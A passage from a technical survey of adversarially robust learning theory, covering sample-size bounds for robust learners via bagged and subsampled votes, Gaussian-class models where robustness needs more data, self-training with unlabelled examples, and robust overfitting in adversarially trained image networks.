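2. It groups the points in the training balls by which of the resulting classifiers get them wrong, and keeps one point from each group. This replaces infinitely many points with a finite list.
3. It runs a boosting algorithm on the list. Each round gives more weight to points that earlier choices got wrong, then picks a classifier that errs on less than a third of the total weight. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are correct at every point.
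4. It keeps a selection of order v* of these classifiers, chosen so that the share of correct votes at any point changes by less than 1/18, and returns their majority vote.

v* is the *dual VC dimension*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers for which every possible combination of answers occurs at some input. A small v* limits how many voting patterns the inputs can produce, so a few randomly chosen classifiers can represent the full vote at every input at once.

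Each classifier in the vote comes from order v examples, so order v·v* examples determine the whole vote. The other examples can then serve almost as test data, after a correction for the choice of which examples to use. The resulting sample size is of order

(v v*/α) log(v v*/α) + (1/α) log(1/η).

For linear classifiers v* is only of order v, but in general it can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. With v = 10, this is 2,047, so v·v* can reach 20,470, compared with 10 for learning without an adversary. The computation is also infeasible for most purposes, since n^v is 10^30 with v = 10 and 1,000 examples.

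### Three classifiers and their vote

We can see why a vote helps with a single input and three classifiers that each err at a different point of its ball:

| | At a | At b | At c | Elsewhere in the ball | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | wrong | right | right | right | 1 |
| Second classifier | right | wrong | right | right | 1 |
| Third classifier | right | right | wrong | right | 1 |
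| Majority vote | right | right | right | right | 0 |

The adversary can defeat each of the three classifiers alone, but to defeat the vote it needs a single point where at least two of them are wrong. The average of the three adversarial losses is 1, but at most 1/3 of the classifiers are wrong at any single point. The values differ because the average is computed after maximizing each classifier's loss over the ball, and the 1/3 comes from averaging over classifiers at each point and then maximizing. If all three classifiers erred at a, both values would be 1 and the vote would fail too.

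Montasser (2026) proves in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that, in the realizable case, the second number is small for RERMs trained on different samples. For each input x, fix one allowed point φ(x) before drawing the sample. Predicting the label of x from φ(x) is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most v. RERM makes no training errors on this problem because it is correct everywhere in the training balls. Ordinary PAC bounds therefore limit how often RERM errs at φ(x) for a fresh input x.

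Let φ(x) be the point that the largest share of RERMs get wrong, counting over all the samples the learner might have drawn, and let a(x) be that share. Since φ(x) does not depend on any particular sample, the limit applies to it, and the average of a(x)² over fresh inputs is at most a constant times v/n. Therefore a(x) can reach 1/2, the level at which the vote fails, for at most a fraction of order v/n of the inputs.

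The same argument doesn't work for a single RERM. The adversary picks its point after seeing the classifier, so the point depends on the sample.

### Votes from bootstrap samples

In practice, the learner has only one sample, so Montasser creates others from it by *bagging* (bootstrap aggregating), which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. In each round, the learner picks a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t in the sample, and runs RERM on them. After on the order of v* + log(1/η) rounds, the learner returns the majority vote of the resulting predictors.

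In the realizable case, with probability at least 1 − η, the population adversarial risk of this vote is at most of order (v + log(1/η))/n, so a sample size of order (v + log(1/η))/α is enough to make this risk at most α. The dual VC dimension affects only the number of rounds.

To prove this, Montasser tests the vote on examples left out of training. A RERM trained on an example is correct throughout that example's ball, so every wrong vote there comes from a RERM trained without it. When each bootstrap sample is n − 1 draws from n examples, at least 1/e (about 37%) of the samples omit any given example. The share of wrong votes among RERMs trained without the example is therefore at most e (about 2.7) times the share among all RERMs. The earlier argument makes the share among all RERMs small for most examples, so the share among those trained without the example is small too.

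The rounds don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. Boosting rounds have to run in sequence because each round's weights depend on the earlier results.

### Counting the examples that a vote gets wrong

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently reached the same rate by choosing the subsamples differently. They keep each training example with probability 1/2 and run RERM on those kept. In the exact version of their method, each of the 2^n subsets of the sample contributes one vote. The central step of their proof uses only counting.

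Suppose some classifier in the class fits n examples with zero empirical adversarial risk. An example is *hard* if the adversary's attack on it succeeds against the vote formed from the other n − 1. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the number q of hard examples is at most 60v, however large n is.

Each hard example i has a point zᵢ in its ball where the vote formed without i is wrong. Half of the 2^n subsets omit i, and the vote is over their RERMs, so at least half of these RERMs must be wrong at zᵢ. At least a quarter of all subsets therefore produce a RERM that is wrong at zᵢ, and the average RERM is wrong at at least q/4 of the q points.

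Let g be the share of subsets whose RERM is wrong at q/5 or more of the points. The average number of errors over all subsets is at most gq + (1 − g)q/5, which reaches q/4 only if g is at least 1/16.

We now look at which points each of these RERMs gets wrong. According to Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v different patterns of right and wrong answers on q points, if q is at least v. At least 2^n/16 subsets produce a pattern with q/5 or more errors, so some single pattern of this kind must come from at least

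2^n / (16 (eq/v)^v)

subsets. But a RERM never errs in the ball of an example it was trained on. All the subsets with this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/v)^v.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q. For v = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails there and for every larger q. The same calculation rules out q > 60v for every other v.

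The expected adversarial risk of a vote trained on n examples is at most 60v/(n + 1), by the same leave-one-out argument that Campi and colleagues used. With v = 10, about 12,000 examples reduce this bound to 5%. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − η, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a separate vote on the first t examples for each of many values of t, and return the majority of those votes.

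The bound is of little use for large networks. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, 60v/(n + 1) is below 1 only if v is at most 833, and large networks have far higher VC dimensions. The constant 60 could probably be smaller, but even a constant near 1 would not bring the bound below 1 for these networks.

### When no classifier has zero risk

In the agnostic case, a RERM may err on its training examples, so the last step of the count fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare the errors on kept and omitted examples. The RERM makes no more adversarial errors on the kept examples than the best classifier for the full sample does. The difference between the number of errors on omitted and kept examples is a sum with random signs, as in the definition of Rademacher complexity, and the VC dimension limits it to order √(vn).

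A fixed majority rule is also too crude because it ignores how close each vote was. The learner records the share of RERMs that vote for one of the labels and averages this share over votes formed from different numbers of examples. It then chooses the cutoff between the two labels using about a third of the sample, held out for this purpose.

Let R* be the lowest population adversarial risk in the class. With probability at least 1 − η, the learner's risk is at most

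R* + C ( √( R* (v + log(1/η)) / n ) + (v + log(1/η)) / n ),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the class, the map or the distribution. If R* is zero, the square root vanishes and the sample size is of order v/α. Otherwise, order v/α² examples are enough. Montasser also covers the agnostic case, by boosting bagged votes, but his bound contains an additional factor of log² n inside a square root.

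Leaving out the terms for η, the sample sizes compare as follows:

| | Zero risk attainable | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | v/α | v/α² |
| Montasser and colleagues | v v*/α, times a logarithm | v v*/α², times logarithms |
| Montasser | v/α | v/α², times a squared logarithm |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | v/α | v/α² |

The sample size in the last row can't be reduced by more than a constant factor if it must suffice for every perturbation map. One such map leaves every input unchanged, which makes the task ordinary learning, and ordinary learning needs this many examples.

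Both preprints are only weeks old, so other researchers have had little time to check them. Two quite different proofs support the realizable rate, and one is short enough to work through by hand. Only the September preprint supports the agnostic rate without logarithmic factors.

In the agnostic case, the guarantee is also only relative to R*, so if every classifier in the class is easy to attack, the vote may be too.

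### The number of RERM calls

Bagging needs order v* calls to RERM, and Montasser proves that this is unavoidable in general for learners that know the class only through the classifiers RERM returns. For every v, he constructs classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1. For any learner that makes fewer than v* calls on these classes, there is a distribution with an attainable risk of zero on which its adversarial risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has.

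For v = 1, v* is 3, so two calls are not enough. Suppose they return classifiers f₁ and f₂. The class has an input u where every classifier except f₁ answers +1, and an input w where every classifier except f₂ answers −1:

| | At u | At w |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −1 | −1 |
| f₂ | +1 | +1 |
| All other classifiers | +1 | −1 |

The classifier with zero adversarial risk is very unlikely to be f₁ or f₂, because the class is huge and the sample leaves many candidates. When it is neither, the correct labels are +1 at u and −1 at w. But f₁ and f₂ each give the same answer at both inputs, so no combination of their answers can distinguish u from w. The construction also shuffles the inputs at random, so the learner can't tell them apart by position. The learner therefore mislabels at least one of u and w, and the adversary can move a positive input to u or a negative one to w.

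Ordinary learning has no such requirement. Montasser cites earlier results showing that a vote of three classifiers, each with the lowest clean risk on its own part of the data, achieves the optimal realizable rate. Linear classifiers under attack need only a modest number of calls because their v* is of order v, but 2,046 calls may not be enough for a class with v = 10 and the largest possible v*.

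### Exact minimizers and particular maps

The counting proof requires each RERM to be correct at every point in the ball of each example it trained on. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this, because its attack may miss the worst point and the optimizer may not fit the sample. If a network is wrong somewhere in the ball of a training example, subsets with the same pattern of errors no longer have to omit the same examples, so the bound of 60v no longer follows.

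Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest, as a question for future work, that a vote of adversarially trained networks might still have a smaller robust generalization gap than one network. They report no experiments. The benefit would depend on whether networks trained on different halves of the data err at different points in the ball, because a perturbation that makes most of them err also makes the vote err.

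The rates are also worst cases over perturbation maps, so a particular class and ball may need far fewer examples. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme case in which the class contains every classifier, so v is infinite, but the ball around each input covers the whole space. Only a constant classifier can then have zero adversarial risk, and one example is enough for the learner to choose the right constant.

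They also define the *robust shattering dimension*, which depends on both the class and the map. It is the largest number of points x₁, …, x_m such that each xᵢ lies in the balls of two centres, one for each label, and for every choice of labels some classifier gives the chosen label to the entire ball around the matching centre. This dimension is never larger than v. In the realizable case, the sample size must be at least on the order of this dimension divided by α, but in 2019 nobody knew whether that many examples are also enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri still list an exact characterization for each pair of class and map as an open problem.

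For some classes, a proper learner also works under every map. Hanneke and Shaeiri show this using the *projection number*, the smallest integer k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class matches their majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of them disagree with it. If k is finite, the learner can output such a member instead of the majority vote, and a sample size of order (k v log k + log(1/η))/α is enough in the realizable case. The class on which proper learners fail has no finite k, because the majority of many classifiers from one group outputs +1 throughout that group's balls and no classifier in the class does.

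### Relaxed goals

The exponential bound from 2019 gave researchers a reason to look for easier versions of the problem. One of them, *tolerance*, compares the learner's risk at radius ε with the lowest risk in the class at a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)ε. This is easier because the lowest risk can't fall as the radius grows.

According to Montasser, the best earlier bound for tolerant learning in d dimensions, by Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, was of order v (log v + d log(1 + 1/γ))/α, ignoring further logarithms. For images with d = 3,072 and γ = 0.1, the term with d is about 7,400. The new realizable bound contains neither d nor γ and applies even when γ is zero, so tolerance no longer has an advantage in sample size. It may still permit simpler learners, since Hanneke and Shaeiri cite "almost proper" ones for the tolerant problem, although fully proper learners can fail even with tolerance.

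Another simplification limits the number of perturbations per input to k, a condition that digital images meet. Montasser cites a bound by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour showing that a single RERM needs on the order of v log k/α examples, ignoring other logarithmic factors. For the 17^3072 whole-level changes counted earlier for universal perturbations, log k is about 8,700. So RERM succeeds on such images with enough examples if v is finite, but its guarantee may require thousands of times as many examples as the guarantee for a vote. Montasser and colleagues note that proper learners sometimes can't avoid a factor of log k.

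A third approach weakens the adversary's control over the exact point. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024), the adversary chooses one of k distributions of perturbations for each input, and chance then picks the point. The loss is the highest expected error over the k distributions. A finite VC dimension is then enough for a proper learner, with a sample size of order

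(1/α²) [ v log(mk/α) + log(1/η) ]

in the agnostic case. Here m is the number of perturbations the learner draws from each distribution for each training example, and it must be at least of order (1/α²) log(1/α). For α = 0.05, that is about 1,200, apart from a constant factor.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) devotes a chapter to *probabilistically robust learning*, which aims for correct predictions on most perturbations rather than all.

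Both goals remove the obstacle in the 2019 construction. Each classifier there errs only at isolated points, and random noise with a density hits such a point with probability zero. Any classifier from the right group would therefore meet either goal, and the learner would not need a vote. But an adversary that can find an isolated point still succeeds, so these goals suit random disturbances better than deliberate attacks.

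With the new rates, the case for relaxed goals depends more on computation than on data. A proper learner trains one classifier and runs it once per prediction, whereas a vote may need on the order of v* classifiers, and its guarantee requires an exact RERM for each.

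## Sample sizes for particular distributions

A sample size that suffices for every distribution has to be large enough for the hardest one. Many distributions need far fewer examples, but on some of them an adversary greatly increases the number a learner needs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for two Gaussian classes in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their setting, a single example can be enough for low clean risk, but the number needed for low adversarial risk grows roughly like √d, where d is the input dimension.

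### Two Gaussian classes

The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yμ + σg, where μ is a fixed vector that the learner doesn't know, g consists of d independent standard Gaussian values, and σ sets the amount of noise. Inputs therefore scatter around μ or −μ, depending on their label. Schmidt and colleagues take μ to have Euclidean length √d, so its coordinates are about 1 in size, and consider max-norm attacks of radius ε.

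Their learner flips the sign of the negative examples and averages:

w = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

It then predicts the sign of w·x. In the following results, c stands for a constant that may differ from one place to the next.

- **Clean risk:** if σ ≤ c d^(1/4), a single example gives a clean risk of at most 1% with high probability.
- **Adversarial risk:** under the same kind of limit on σ, the adversarial risk is at most 1% with high probability if n ≥ c ε²√d, for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. For smaller ε, one example is enough.
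- **Every learner:** if σ = c d^(1/4) and nature draws each coordinate of μ from a standard Gaussian, any learning algorithm has an expected adversarial risk of at least ½(1 − 1/d) when n ≤ c ε²√d / log d.

With fewer examples than the last bound requires, a learned classifier does almost no better than one that ignores its input, which has an adversarial risk of ½. The sufficient and necessary sample sizes differ only by a factor of order log d.

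### Ten thousand coordinates

Take d = 10,000, μ = (1, …, 1), σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. The second result only covers radii up to ¼, but we can calculate the risk of a linear classifier directly.

The margin of a fresh example, y w·x, is Gaussian with mean μ·w and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. By the dual-norm formula, the adversary can lower it by ε‖w‖₁. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, this gives the closed forms in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019):

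clean risk = Φ( −μ·w / (σ‖w‖₂) )

adversarial risk = Φ( −(μ·w − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

Each weight is 1 plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s = σ/√n. Since there are 10,000 weights, sums over them stay close to their expected values, so for a typical sample

- μ·w ≈ 10,000,
- ‖w‖₂ ≈ 100 √(1 + s²), and
- ‖w‖₁ ≈ 10,000 m, where m = s√(2/π) e^(−1/(2s²)) + 2Φ(1/s) − 1 is the mean absolute value of a weight.

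For n = 1, s is 5, so ‖w‖₂ is about 510 and m is about 4.07. The clean margin has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 5 × 510 = 2,550. Zero is 3.92 standard deviations below the mean, so the clean risk is 0.004%. The adversary subtracts 0.5 × 40,690 = 20,345 from the margin. This moves the mean to −10,345, which is 4.06 standard deviations below zero, so the adversarial risk is 99.998%.

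The same steps for larger samples give:

| | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in each weight, s | 5 | 2.5 | 1.58 |
| Standard deviation of the margin, σ‖w‖₂ | 2,550 | 1,346 | 935 |
| Mean margin without an attack | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reduction by the adversary, ε‖w‖₁ | 20,345 | 10,761 | 7,529 |
| Mean margin under attack | −10,345 | −761 | 2,471 |
| Clean population risk | 0.004% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
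| Population adversarial risk | 99.998% | 71% | 0.4% |
| Empirical adversarial risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four examples, the classifier is almost perfect on clean inputs but does worse under attack than a classifier that ignores its input. Its adversarial risk is between about 65% and 77% for two thirds of samples. With a fifth example, the typical adversarial risk falls to 43%.

After one example, 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. On a clean input, these errors largely cancel in the sum of 10,000 terms, but under attack they don't, because the adversary gains from the size of every weight, whether signal or noise.

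The training examples do not show this. With n = 1, the only training example is yw, so its margin is ‖w‖₂² = 260,000, which the attack reduces by only 20,345. More generally, each training example contributes its own noise to w, which adds about σ²d/n to its margin. The margins under attack average about 61,700 for n = 4 and 27,500 for n = 10, both more than twenty standard deviations above zero. The averaged classifier is therefore a RERM for each of these samples, even though the learner did not take an adversary into account.

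If we raise d to 100 million and σ to 50, which keeps σ at half of d^(1/4), one example still gives a clean risk of about 0.003%, but it takes about 480 examples instead of five to bring the adversarial risk below 50%. The sample size grows with √d, so it increases by a factor of about 100 when the dimension increases by a factor of 10,000.

### Why no learner can avoid the cost

Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound holds for any learner. The proof draws μ at random and considers how much a learner can infer about it from n examples. Given the sample, fresh positive inputs follow a Gaussian distribution around z, the learner's best estimate of μ, and fresh negative inputs follow the same distribution around −z. With few examples, z is close to zero. If no coordinate of z exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract z from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both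 classes then have the same distribution around zero, and any classifier gets half of the inputs wrong.

This attack uses only one perturbation per class and works against every classifier trained on that sample. It also gives an explicit bound:

expected adversarial risk ≥ ½ P( √(n/(σ² + n)) · (largest of d absolute standard Gaussian values) ≤ ε ).

For d = 10,000 and σ = 5, the bound is nearly zero even at n = 1, so a learner could still do better than averaging in the worked example. For σ = 10 and n = 1, every learner has an expected adversarial risk of at least 49.7%, while averaging has a clean risk of about 16%. At n = 2, the bound drops to 1.4%. Bhagoji and colleagues later derived an optimal learning rule for this version of the problem, in which μ is drawn at random.

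The randomness of μ matters because a learner that knew in advance that all coordinates of μ were equal and positive could use equal weights and wouldn't need any examples.

The Gaussian classes overlap slightly. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives a case where the classes are well separated and learning a linear classifier also takes more examples under attack.

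### Coordinates with only two values

In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, the number of extra samples needed for robustness depends on the type of classifier. Every input coordinate is −1 or +1. The positive class has a pattern θ of these values, the negative class has the pattern −θ, and each coordinate of an input matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ.

If τ ≥ c d^(−1/4), a linear classifier built from one example again has a clean risk of at most 1% with high probability. For linear classifiers under attack, suppose nature picks θ uniformly at random, τ = c d^(−1/4) and ε < 3τ. For any γ between 0 and ½, every algorithm that returns a linear classifier then has an expected adversarial risk of at least ½ − γ when

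n ≤ c ε²γ²d / log(d/γ).

This grows almost like √d, since ε is at most of order d^(−1/4). At radii above 3τ, no linear classifier has low adversarial risk, however many examples the learner has.

A nonlinear classifier can avoid needing extra examples by first replacing every coordinate with its sign. If ε < 1, the adversary can't change the sign of a coordinate that started at −1 or +1, so this step restores the original input. The adversarial risk then equals the clean risk, and one example is enough.

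For example, when d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate matches its pattern with probability 60%. The classifier w = yx from a typical single example has a mean margin of 400 on fresh inputs with a standard deviation of 98, so its clean risk is about 0.002%. An adversary with a radius of 0.1 lowers each margin by 1,000 and causes an error on almost every input. Even a linear classifier that uses the true pattern as its weights has a mean margin of 2,000, which an adversary with a radius of 0.2 can reduce to zero. Adding the sign step to the single-example classifier keeps its risk at about 0.002% for every radius below 1.

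The pixels of MNIST digits are mostly close to black or white. Schmidt and colleagues found that a fixed thresholding layer reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixel values vary more continuously.

### Room below the worst case

The Gaussian result is consistent with the 2026 finding that, up to constant factors, the distribution-free sample size is the same with and without an adversary. That finding compares the hardest distribution for clean learning with the hardest one for robust learning, so the sample sizes can still differ on a particular distribution.

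Linear classifiers of the form w·x in 10,000 dimensions have VC dimension 10,000. In one clean problem that needs many examples, each input has a 1 in one coordinate and 0 everywhere else. All 10,000 positions are equally likely, and a coin toss determines the label for each position. A linear classifier can fit any labelling, so an example gives the learner the label at its own position and no information about the others. To reach an expected clean risk of 5%, the learner has to see 90% of the positions, which takes about 23,000 examples.

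In the Gaussian problem, one example is enough to classify clean inputs, because all its coordinates help to classify every other input. An adversary can therefore raise the required sample size from one to order √d, which is still far below the distribution-free sample size of order d/α for a target error of α. With d = 10,000 and α = 1%, d/α is a million, whereas the ten examples above gave an adversarial risk of 0.4%.

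Hanneke and Shaeiri note the contrast with the Gaussian model, where robust learning needs extra samples. Both results hold, but the Gaussian one is more relevant to someone who already has enough data for a good classifier on clean inputs, since the same data may be far too little for a robust one.

### Unlabelled examples

In the Gaussian model, most of the additional examples don't need labels. A classifier's adversarial risk is at most its clean risk plus the probability that its prediction changes somewhere in the ball around an input. Carmon and colleagues observe that checking whether a prediction is stable doesn't inherently require a label. They use *self-training*, where a learner fits a first classifier to the labelled examples, uses it to label the other inputs, and then trains on these newly labelled inputs.

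In the worked example, one labelled example gives a classifier that is wrong on about 0.004% of clean inputs. With probability above 99.9%, it labels all ten further inputs correctly. If it does, averaging those ten gives the same classifier as ten labelled examples would, with an adversarial risk of about 0.4%.

Carmon and colleagues prove this for less accurate first classifiers too. They set σ = (n₀d)^(1/4), which makes n₀ labelled examples enough for an expected clean risk of at most 1/3. If ε is below ½ and ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds a certain constant, then:

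| Labelled examples | Unlabelled examples | Expected adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| at most ε²√(n₀d) / (8 log d) | none | at least ½(1 − 1/d), for any learner |
| at least 4ε²√(n₀d) | none | at most 0.1% |
| at least n₀ | at least 288ε²√(n₀d) | at most 0.1% |

Self-training tolerates wrong labels because they mostly shorten the average without changing its direction. If a third of the labels are wrong, the signal in the average shrinks from μ to about μ/3, but rescaling w doesn't change any prediction. The noise shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows, so w ends up pointing in nearly the same direction as μ.

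The theorem assumes that the unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues also consider a mixture in which only a share ρ of the unlabelled inputs is relevant and the rest is noise around zero. The total number of unlabelled inputs needed then grows by a factor of 1/ρ², so if one in ten is relevant, self-training needs a hundred times as many. They show that self-training can't improve on this factor by more than a constant.

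For Gaussian classes, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also obtained an unlabelled sample size of order ε²√d, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) similarly showed that robust learning can be almost as easy as clean learning. All these results concern simple models in which a few labels already give a useful clean classifier.

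### Coordinates the adversary can cancel

Averaging works well in the worked example because all the coordinates of μ are equal. In general, the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk gives less weight to coordinates that the adversary can cancel. Under max-norm attacks with equal noise in every coordinate, its weight for coordinate j has the sign of μⱼ and magnitude |μⱼ| − ε, or is 0 if |μⱼ| is below ε.

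*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) notes that averaging can leave an excess risk that more data cannot remove. Its simulations use d = 50, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, and the mean μ has one strong coordinate and 49 coordinates of 0.1. If the strong coordinate is 0.6, the best classifier uses only that coordinate, with an adversarial risk of 30.9%. The averaged classifier approaches w = μ, which also uses the 49 coordinates that the adversary can cancel, and its risk approaches 37.2%.

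Dan and colleagues instead estimate the mean and the covariance of the noise, and then correct the mean for the attack. Let r be the distance between the class centres, in standard deviations of the noise, after the adversary has moved them as close together as it can. The lowest adversarial risk is Φ(−r/2), and the excess risk of their classifier is at most of order

r e^(−r²/8) d/n.

No learner can do much better on all problems with the same r. Clean learning has nearly the same rate, with the original distance between the centres in place of r, so the adversary affects the rate by bringing the classes closer together. For the earlier example of two Gaussians 4 standard deviations apart, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 reduces the distance to 3 and makes the exponential factor e^((16 − 9)/8) ≈ 2.4 times as large. With larger distances and radii, this ratio can grow exponentially with d.

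This analysis requires more examples than dimensions because the method inverts the estimated covariance matrix. It therefore doesn't apply to the first ten examples in 10,000 dimensions, where the √d effect appears.

### More data and worse clean performance

More data can also make a robust classifier worse on clean inputs. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) study how much higher a robust classifier's population loss on clean inputs is than that of an ordinarily trained classifier. This difference is not the robust generalization gap, which compares adversarial risks.

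The classes are Gaussian, with independent noise in each coordinate and nonnegative μⱼ. The loss is −y w·x, and each weight lies between −W and W. Let aⱼ be coordinate j of the averaged examples. Ordinary training sets each weight to W or −W, whichever matches the sign of aⱼ. Robust training does the same if |aⱼ| > ε and otherwise sets the weight to 0.

If ε is larger than every μⱼ, the difference in clean loss grows with every additional example. If ε is smaller than every positive μⱼ, it first grows and eventually shrinks. With equal means μ₀ and noise σ₀ in all coordinates, it grows at least as long as

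n < max{ 3/2, 2 log(1/(1 − ε/μ₀)) } (σ₀/μ₀)².

For μ₀ = 1, σ₀ = 2 and ε = 0.9, the limit is 18 examples. It grows to infinity as ε approaches μ₀, but only logarithmically.

In this model, the robust classifier's expected population adversarial loss falls with n at every radius, even when its expected clean loss rises. For example, for a single coordinate with μ = 1, σ = 2, W = 1 and ε = 1.5, the expected clean loss rises from −0.30 to −0.006 as n goes from 1 to 100, while the expected adversarial loss falls from 0.46 to 0.003. With one example, the learner often gives the coordinate nonzero weight, although the adversary can shift it by more than its mean. With 100 examples, it almost always sets the weight to zero, which minimizes the population adversarial loss.

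When ε exceeds every μⱼ, the adversary can also make the two classes coincide, so no classifier has an adversarial error rate below ½. The difference therefore grows permanently only where robustness is impossible anyway.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, follow the clean loss of the robust classifier itself in the same model. They state that it falls with n for small radii, eventually rises for large ones, and falls, rises and falls again for radii slightly below the means. The last pattern doesn't follow from their definition of the learner. By that definition, the expected weight is

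W [ Φ((μ − ε)√n/σ) + Φ((μ + ε)√n/σ) − 1 ],

which increases with n whenever ε < μ, so the clean loss can only fall. The stated pattern does appear if coordinates with |aⱼ| < ε receive a full weight of the wrong sign instead of zero, but that choice wouldn't minimize the empirical adversarial loss.

Min and colleagues also give an example with the 0-1 loss that doesn't have this problem. Inputs lie in N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ, and all points are equally likely. Training sets a threshold height for each column, using the one closest to 0 if several are equally good. Suppose ε is between 2μ and ½. In a column without training examples, the threshold stays at 0, which classifies both points correctly on clean inputs but misclassifies both under attack. Once the column has an example, training moves the threshold far enough to classify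 one class correctly under attack, but the other class is then misclassified even without an attack.

As the share of columns with an example grows from 0 to 1, the clean risk therefore rises from 0 to ½ and the adversarial risk falls from 1 to ½. With N = 10 and ten examples, the clean risk averages about 33% and the adversarial risk about 67%. More data lowers clean accuracy here because it helps the learner reduce adversarial risk, which at this radius conflicts with classifying clean inputs correctly.

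## The measured gap in image classifiers and language models

When researchers train an image network against attacks, its adversarial error on new images often falls and then rises, while its error on the training images keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, documented this across several data sets and named it *robust overfitting*. By contrast, an ordinary network's clean test error usually keeps falling even after the network fits every training image.

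### Training past the best point

Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment at a max-norm radius of 8/255 and tested the network throughout training with a ten-step attack. They reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. The adversarial error on test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first reduction. It rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the adversarial loss on the training images kept falling.

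The same thing happened on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and ImageNet. These are the adversarial test errors under max-norm attacks:

| | Radius | Lowest during training | At the end | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
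| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

Under Euclidean attacks, the increase was between 1.2 and 5.7 points on the first three data sets and 31.8 points on ImageNet.

The robust generalization gap can grow without robust overfitting if the training error falls while the test error stays the same, which does no harm on new images. In these experiments the test error rose, so the extra training made the networks less robust.

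Picking the lowest of about 200 test errors makes that figure slightly too low. But even if both CIFAR-10 figures were off by 2.1 points, the most that this many comparisons allow, about half of the 8.2-point increase would remain.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training when the error on held-out images is lowest. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images for this purpose and trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. The version they selected had an adversarial test error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% of the version that did best on the test images.

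Early stopping also changed the comparison between training methods. TRADES, which balances errors on clean and perturbed images, had a published error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a substantial improvement over ordinary adversarial training. But that figure came from a network saved before training ended, and when Rice and colleagues continued TRADES training to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. Ordinary adversarial training, stopped at its best point and tested with the same type of attack on the same network design, had an error of 42.3%.

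Other common remedies for overfitting helped less. The ResNet-18's final error was between 48.8% and 55.2% with penalties on large weights, or with training images that were partly masked or blended together. Reducing the learning rate more gradually made the test error rise more smoothly but did not prevent the rise. Wider networks reached a lower minimum error, but their error also rose if training continued.

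Self-training with 500,000 extra images was the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping. It reduced the lowest error to 40.2%. The error then varied widely from one pass to the next and averaged 47.1% at the end, so early stopping was still necessary.

### Synthetic images, larger networks and longer training

Most of the later progress on CIFAR-10 has come from training on images produced by *diffusion models*, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) compare their results with earlier ones in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. The following accuracies are for a max-norm radius of 8/255 under AutoAttack. WRN stands for wide residual network and is followed by the network's depth and width. ViT stands for vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information from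 them.

| Network | Synthetic images | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |

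The first million synthetic images came with a gain of eight points, even though the second network has fewer layers than the first. Training was also twice as long, but doubling it again with the same images added only 0.6 points, so most of the gain probably came from the images.

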